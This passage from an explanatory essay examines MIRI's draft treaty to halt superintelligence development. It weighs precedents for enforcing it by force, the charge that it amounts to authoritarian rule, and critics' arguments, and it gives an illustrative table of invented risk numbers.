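- **Iraq, 1981.** Yudkowsky cites Israel's airstrike on the unfinished Osirak reactor, and thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In another comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who thought Israel had made the right decision still denied that it was a precedent, because the strike was unlawful and no treaty had sanctioned it.
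- **Iraq, 1998.** The drafts cite Operation Desert Fox, a bombing campaign that followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm but had not expressly authorised the bombing. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly on the strength of intelligence about banned weapons, and found no stockpiles.
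- **Iran, about 2010 and 2025.** The drafts cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' airstrikes of June 2025. Stuxnet did not lead to open war. After the airstrikes, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors. The inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

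The loss of inspections matters because an AI treaty depends on them even more. A strike can destroy a data centre, but the country may still have chips elsewhere, copies of its models and researchers who know how to continue.

### Lawful and unlawful force

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some supporters of faster AI development argued that anyone who believed AI could cause extinction ought to approve of such violence. Yudkowsky had written in March 2023 that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, that sanctions might starve families, and that people who propose such measures should be honest about this. He responded to the argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, explaining why he still saw a difference between an airstrike under a treaty and an attack on an executive.

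Yudkowsky argues that in a well-run state, people can predict lawful force and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows the police won't come for them over taxes. The force comes from a short list of authorities whose rules an ordinary person can learn. He grants that such laws may still be terribly unjust. He also argues that private violence would not work, because if one laboratory closed, its researchers would move to others and Nvidia would sell its chips to someone else.

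Yudkowsky expects some of his fellow libertarians to see no deep moral difference between the two kinds of force, since both threaten people who may never have agreed to the rules. One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it, arguing that in the English Civil War Parliament fought to uphold rules that the king was breaking. A Russian reader described laws written so that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like, and wondered how a ban would work in such countries. Another commenter doubted that coercion could hold back AI as it had held back nuclear weapons, because AI offers much greater commercial rewards.

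Article XII only partly meets Yudkowsky's test for lawful force. A government can prevent an attack by avoiding large clusters and forbidden research, although officials can change the limits. But many countries could attack, because every member may judge the evidence for itself. Requiring a council vote before any attack would bring the treaty closer to what he describes. It would also take time, and under the November draft the United States and China would have a veto.

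### Which countries would refuse

The force needed to maintain a halt depends on which countries stay out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly all the others through political influence, promises of security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions on those that refuse. Above all, they expect leaders to join once they understand the danger, because even a 10% chance of extinction threatens their own countries.

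If leaders came to share MIRI's fears, the treaty would need much less force. But governments can take the risk seriously and still disagree about its size, distrust each other, or believe that they can build superintelligence safely. The September annotations suggest some ways to enforce the treaty among its members without airstrikes. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or chips could be designed to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Neither method would work against a country that had built its own chips outside the treaty.

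Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July, but presented it as a way to share the technology and coordinate rules, not to stop development. In August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but gave neither any power to restrict AI. Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the full restrictions as governments become willing to accept them.

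## Would the treaty amount to an authoritarian world government?

Authoritarianism is rule by people the governed cannot remove, contradict or hold to account. Critics who apply the word to the treaty have three fears. Some fear surveillance and censorship at home, with officials inspecting computers, tracking researchers' careers and banning some publications. Others expect the United States and China to dominate every other country. The most serious fear is a permanent global tyranny. Evidence for one fear may be only weak evidence for the others, because a government can spy on its own scientists without ruling the world, and two great powers can bully smaller states while their own citizens stay free.

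### World government, treaty body or joint rule

A world government would be a single authority that makes and enforces binding rules for every state, and no state could leave it. A treaty body has much less power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites under agreements that governments have accepted. It has no troops, and its main recourse against a violator is to report it to the UN Security Council. Joint rule is a third arrangement, in which two strong states agree on terms and the rest have to accept them.

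The September text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create something close to a treaty body, in which every member votes and helps fund the agency on a scale derived from UN contributions. The November draft is closer to joint rule by the United States and China, since only they vote and fund the regular budget. Scher and colleagues say other countries could negotiate seats on the council, depending on their bargaining power.

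Neither draft creates a world government. The international staff would have no army and no power to tax. Any force would come from member states. They would not have to take part in one another's measures against non-members, but they would have to assist those measures or at least not impede them. Unlike most treaties, however, both drafts would be enforced against countries that haven't joined. They would deny those countries advanced AI chips and let members attack them for breaking a rule they never accepted.

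This gives the charge of domination real support, especially against the November draft. Brazil, for example, would have no vote if it joined and would lose access to the chips if it stayed out. Defenders can answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less equal in one respect, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the drafts ban superintelligence for everyone. But that equality would last only as long as the United States and China wanted it to, because together they could raise the limits or grant themselves exemptions.

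### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the underlying dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilisation, partly because they require scarce materials. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Cities would not last long, because among billions of people a few would want to destroy them.

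Bostrom attributes this vulnerability to the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A civilisation that wanted general protection against black balls would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance. His extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while software and officers watch for forbidden activity. He warns that a tyrant could use such a system, and he presents it for consideration without recommending it.

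MIRI in effect regards superintelligence as what Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. MIRI's draft treaties avoid the mass surveillance Bostrom describes because dangerous training still takes many chips, so inspectors can monitor the buildings that house them instead of monitoring people. If better algorithms made such training possible on a home computer, only Bostrom's harsher remedies, such as that surveillance, would be left.

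### The critics' argument

Put together from several writers, the case against the treaty runs as follows:

1. A halt has to bind everyone, indefinitely.
2. Only an authority able to watch chips and researchers, and to coerce any state, could enforce it.
3. Whoever holds that authority has no outside check.
4. People with such power would probably abuse it or make it permanent.

The critics start from Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which allowed no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. Scher and colleagues reply that the halt would end. They suggest waiting for reliable alignment methods, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry on development. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Each condition is reasonable, but together they could prolong the halt well after researchers had solved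 alignment. If the council had to decide whether to end the halt, either the United States or China could block it. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that eighty years might well be enough. Most people alive at the start of an eighty-year halt would die before it ended.

One way to limit this is to give the treaty a fixed term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Under a fixed term, governments would have to justify the halt again when it expired, but a government that wanted to race would also know when to be ready.

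### How much surveillance and coercion a halt needs

Supporters often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control, but thedavidsj rejects the comparison in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch a reactor without watching the people who use its power. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so strict control would intrude on everyone who relies on them. thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would block only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

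Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that a ban would make little difference to most people's daily lives. Neil Chilson quotes the claim in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* and calls it "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". He argues that a research ban backed by international military force would put the whole world on a permanent wartime footing. Some critics of the book think a treaty would be far too weak to stop AI development when it is so profitable. They think only a world government could stop it, and they don't expect one.

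Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments already have the tools to enforce a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, and notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti thinks that within a few years superintelligence might need so little hardware that nobody could monitor it.

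In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defends the chip controls in Plan A, a proposal separate from MIRI's treaty under which the United States and China would let AI advance slowly beneath a shared limit. He compares the controls to American rules for drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record their sales, which annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulation among American industries. He admits that it would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and calls this a genuine cost to freedom.

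Alexander's comparison fits the chip registers in MIRI's drafts, but not their ban on research. Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, which could be a crime under the MIRI drafts. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers restrictions on research the more dangerous part of a halt. He thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret work on algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than controls on chips. thedavidsj's objection has also become stronger since the drafts appeared, because inspectors worried about finished models would need to know what people ask those models to do.

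States might comply with less coercion than the critics assume. Carlsmith imagines two rivals who each expect a 50% chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing looks better than waiting if the rival races, but it raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% if the rival waits, so each side has good reason to stop once it trusts the other to stop. Inspections could provide much of that trust. The reasoning fails for a leader who doesn't believe these estimates, and the treaty would still depend on force against that leader.

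### Checks on the people in charge

In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar expects a halt to produce a body outside democratic and judicial control, which would start with AI and then ban other technologies it considered dangerous. The November draft partly answers this by giving the United States and China a mutual veto, since two rivals are unlikely to conspire for long. The veto protects the two countries from each other, but it would not help a Kenyan university whose cluster they both wanted to close, or a researcher whose work they both thought dangerous. Leaving the treaty would also be a poor remedy, because a country that left would have to give up its chips and could still be attacked.

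Scher and colleagues expect that narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control could prevent misuse at home, but say little about how these would work. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Such powers are therefore familiar, but these precedents don't show that they are safe. For years the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. Americans had a free press and independent courts to expose and stop the abuse, and Chinese researchers have neither. The treaty would require every government, including the most repressive, to watch its scientists.

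International inspectors can also abuse their access. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Similar abuse seems likely under an AI treaty.

A permanent tyranny is much harder to bring about. thedavidsj fears one, particularly while democracy is weakening in many countries, and thinks it could be worse than no future at all. But a tyranny lasts forever only if its rulers can prevent every rebellion, coup and foreign conquest. An aligned superintelligence might let them do that, and the treaty would ban building one. Enforcement would also stay with separate governments that have their own armies and distrust each other.

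### MIRI's reply that racing is worse

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They mainly answer that the present race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. A private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the world's most powerful technology, and almost nothing could stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to set up institutions that could govern superintelligence.

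This reply fits poorly with MIRI's central claim. Nobody can rule through a superintelligence that ignores its makers, and Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that no one is remotely close to harnessing one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, which would leave less than 10% for all other outcomes, including rule by ten people. Scher and colleagues are still consistent, because they describe only what would happen if someone did control a superintelligence, but by MIRI's own estimates tyranny can be only a minor reason to stop the race.

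The reply is more persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed, since they have more reason to ask who will give the AI its orders. They could also choose a milder remedy such as Plan A, which is meant to prevent the same concentration of power by spreading AI of similar strength across about ten companies in three to six countries. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

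### A comparison with invented numbers

The same arithmetic as for an airstrike applies to the treaty as a whole, which is worth having only if

(extinction risk removed) × (harm of extinction) > (tyranny risk added) × (harm of lasting tyranny).

The tyranny risk added is the treaty's own risk minus the risk from racing, so it can be negative. People can live under a tyranny only if they survive, which means that

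tyranny risk from racing = (1 − extinction risk) × (share of surviving futures that end in tyranny).

The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on the assumption that the treaty would halve the risk of extinction and carry a 10% risk of lasting tyranny.

| Extinction risk from racing | Share of surviving futures that end in tyranny | Tyranny risk from racing | Extinction risk removed | Tyranny risk added | The treaty is worth it if lasting tyranny is |
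|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 45 points | 9.5 points | less than 4.7 times as bad as extinction |
| 90% | 20% | 2% | 45 points | 8 points | less than 5.6 times as bad as extinction |
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 5 points | 5.5 points | less than 0.9 times as bad as extinction |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 5 points | −8 points | bad to any degree |

Someone who thinks extinction from AI is nearly certain should accept the treaty even if tyranny is several times worse than extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the answer depends on what would happen if alignment worked. If the futures in which humanity survived were mostly free, the treaty would be worth it only for people who think tyranny is somewhat less bad than extinction, and thedavidsj may not be one of them. If a fifth of those futures ended in tyranny, the treaty would reduce the risk of both extinction and tyranny. MIRI's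 warning about one to ten people therefore matters most to those who do not share its pessimism about alignment.

Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction reason enough to act, but in this comparison it justifies the treaty only under further assumptions about tyranny and how well the treaty would work. If the treaty removed a tenth of that risk instead of half, the risk would fall by one percentage point, and in the third row tyranny would have to be less than a fifth as bad as extinction for the treaty to be justified. Chilson does not accept the argument that AI threatens extinction at all, so for him almost any added risk of tyranny is too much.

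Delay has a cost as well. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If safe superintelligence would have ended that risk, a thirty-year halt costs about

1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3%.

That would reduce the five-point gain at a 10% risk to about two points, but would hardly matter at 90%. A five-year halt would subtract only half a point. Carlsmith concludes that waiting is worth it as long as each year reduces AI risk by more than it increases risk from other sources. He thinks this would be easy for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

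### Carlsmith's position between the camps

Carlsmith supports building the means to slow AI down and thinks a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, because governments can't reliably verify that nobody is improving algorithms. He also disagrees with those who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and campaign only for a ban.

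Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially when governments allow development to resume. Within one country, a regulator can approve a product without controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but leaves competing manufacturers to build them. A neutral body could not easily do this between rival powers, because an American developer seeking approval would have to show its methods to international inspectors, some of whom might pass them to China. Governments might then pool all development in one project, or one country might use military supremacy to impose its own rules. He is particularly wary of a single dominant power, even a democratic one.

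MIRI's drafts postpone this problem, since nobody would approve more powerful systems during the halt. It would return after the halt with the globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest. If that project were the only one allowed to build superintelligence, its directors would have the power that the treaty had denied to everyone else. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site of the AI research group fast.ai, makes an early version of this objection. It argues that if regulation leaves the strongest models to a few groups that can afford to train them or are willing to steal them, those groups could become more powerful than any state. The essay recommends open-source development instead, which MIRI would reject because nobody can recall a model after its release.

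A halt could also help governments that are already authoritarian. China might catch up with democracies in AI, leaving them with a stronger rival if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

To limit abuse, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for powers. The November draft provides neither divided oversight nor an end date. He still considers international restraint worth serious effort, but he wants its advocates to accept that new evidence could count against a particular scheme even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.
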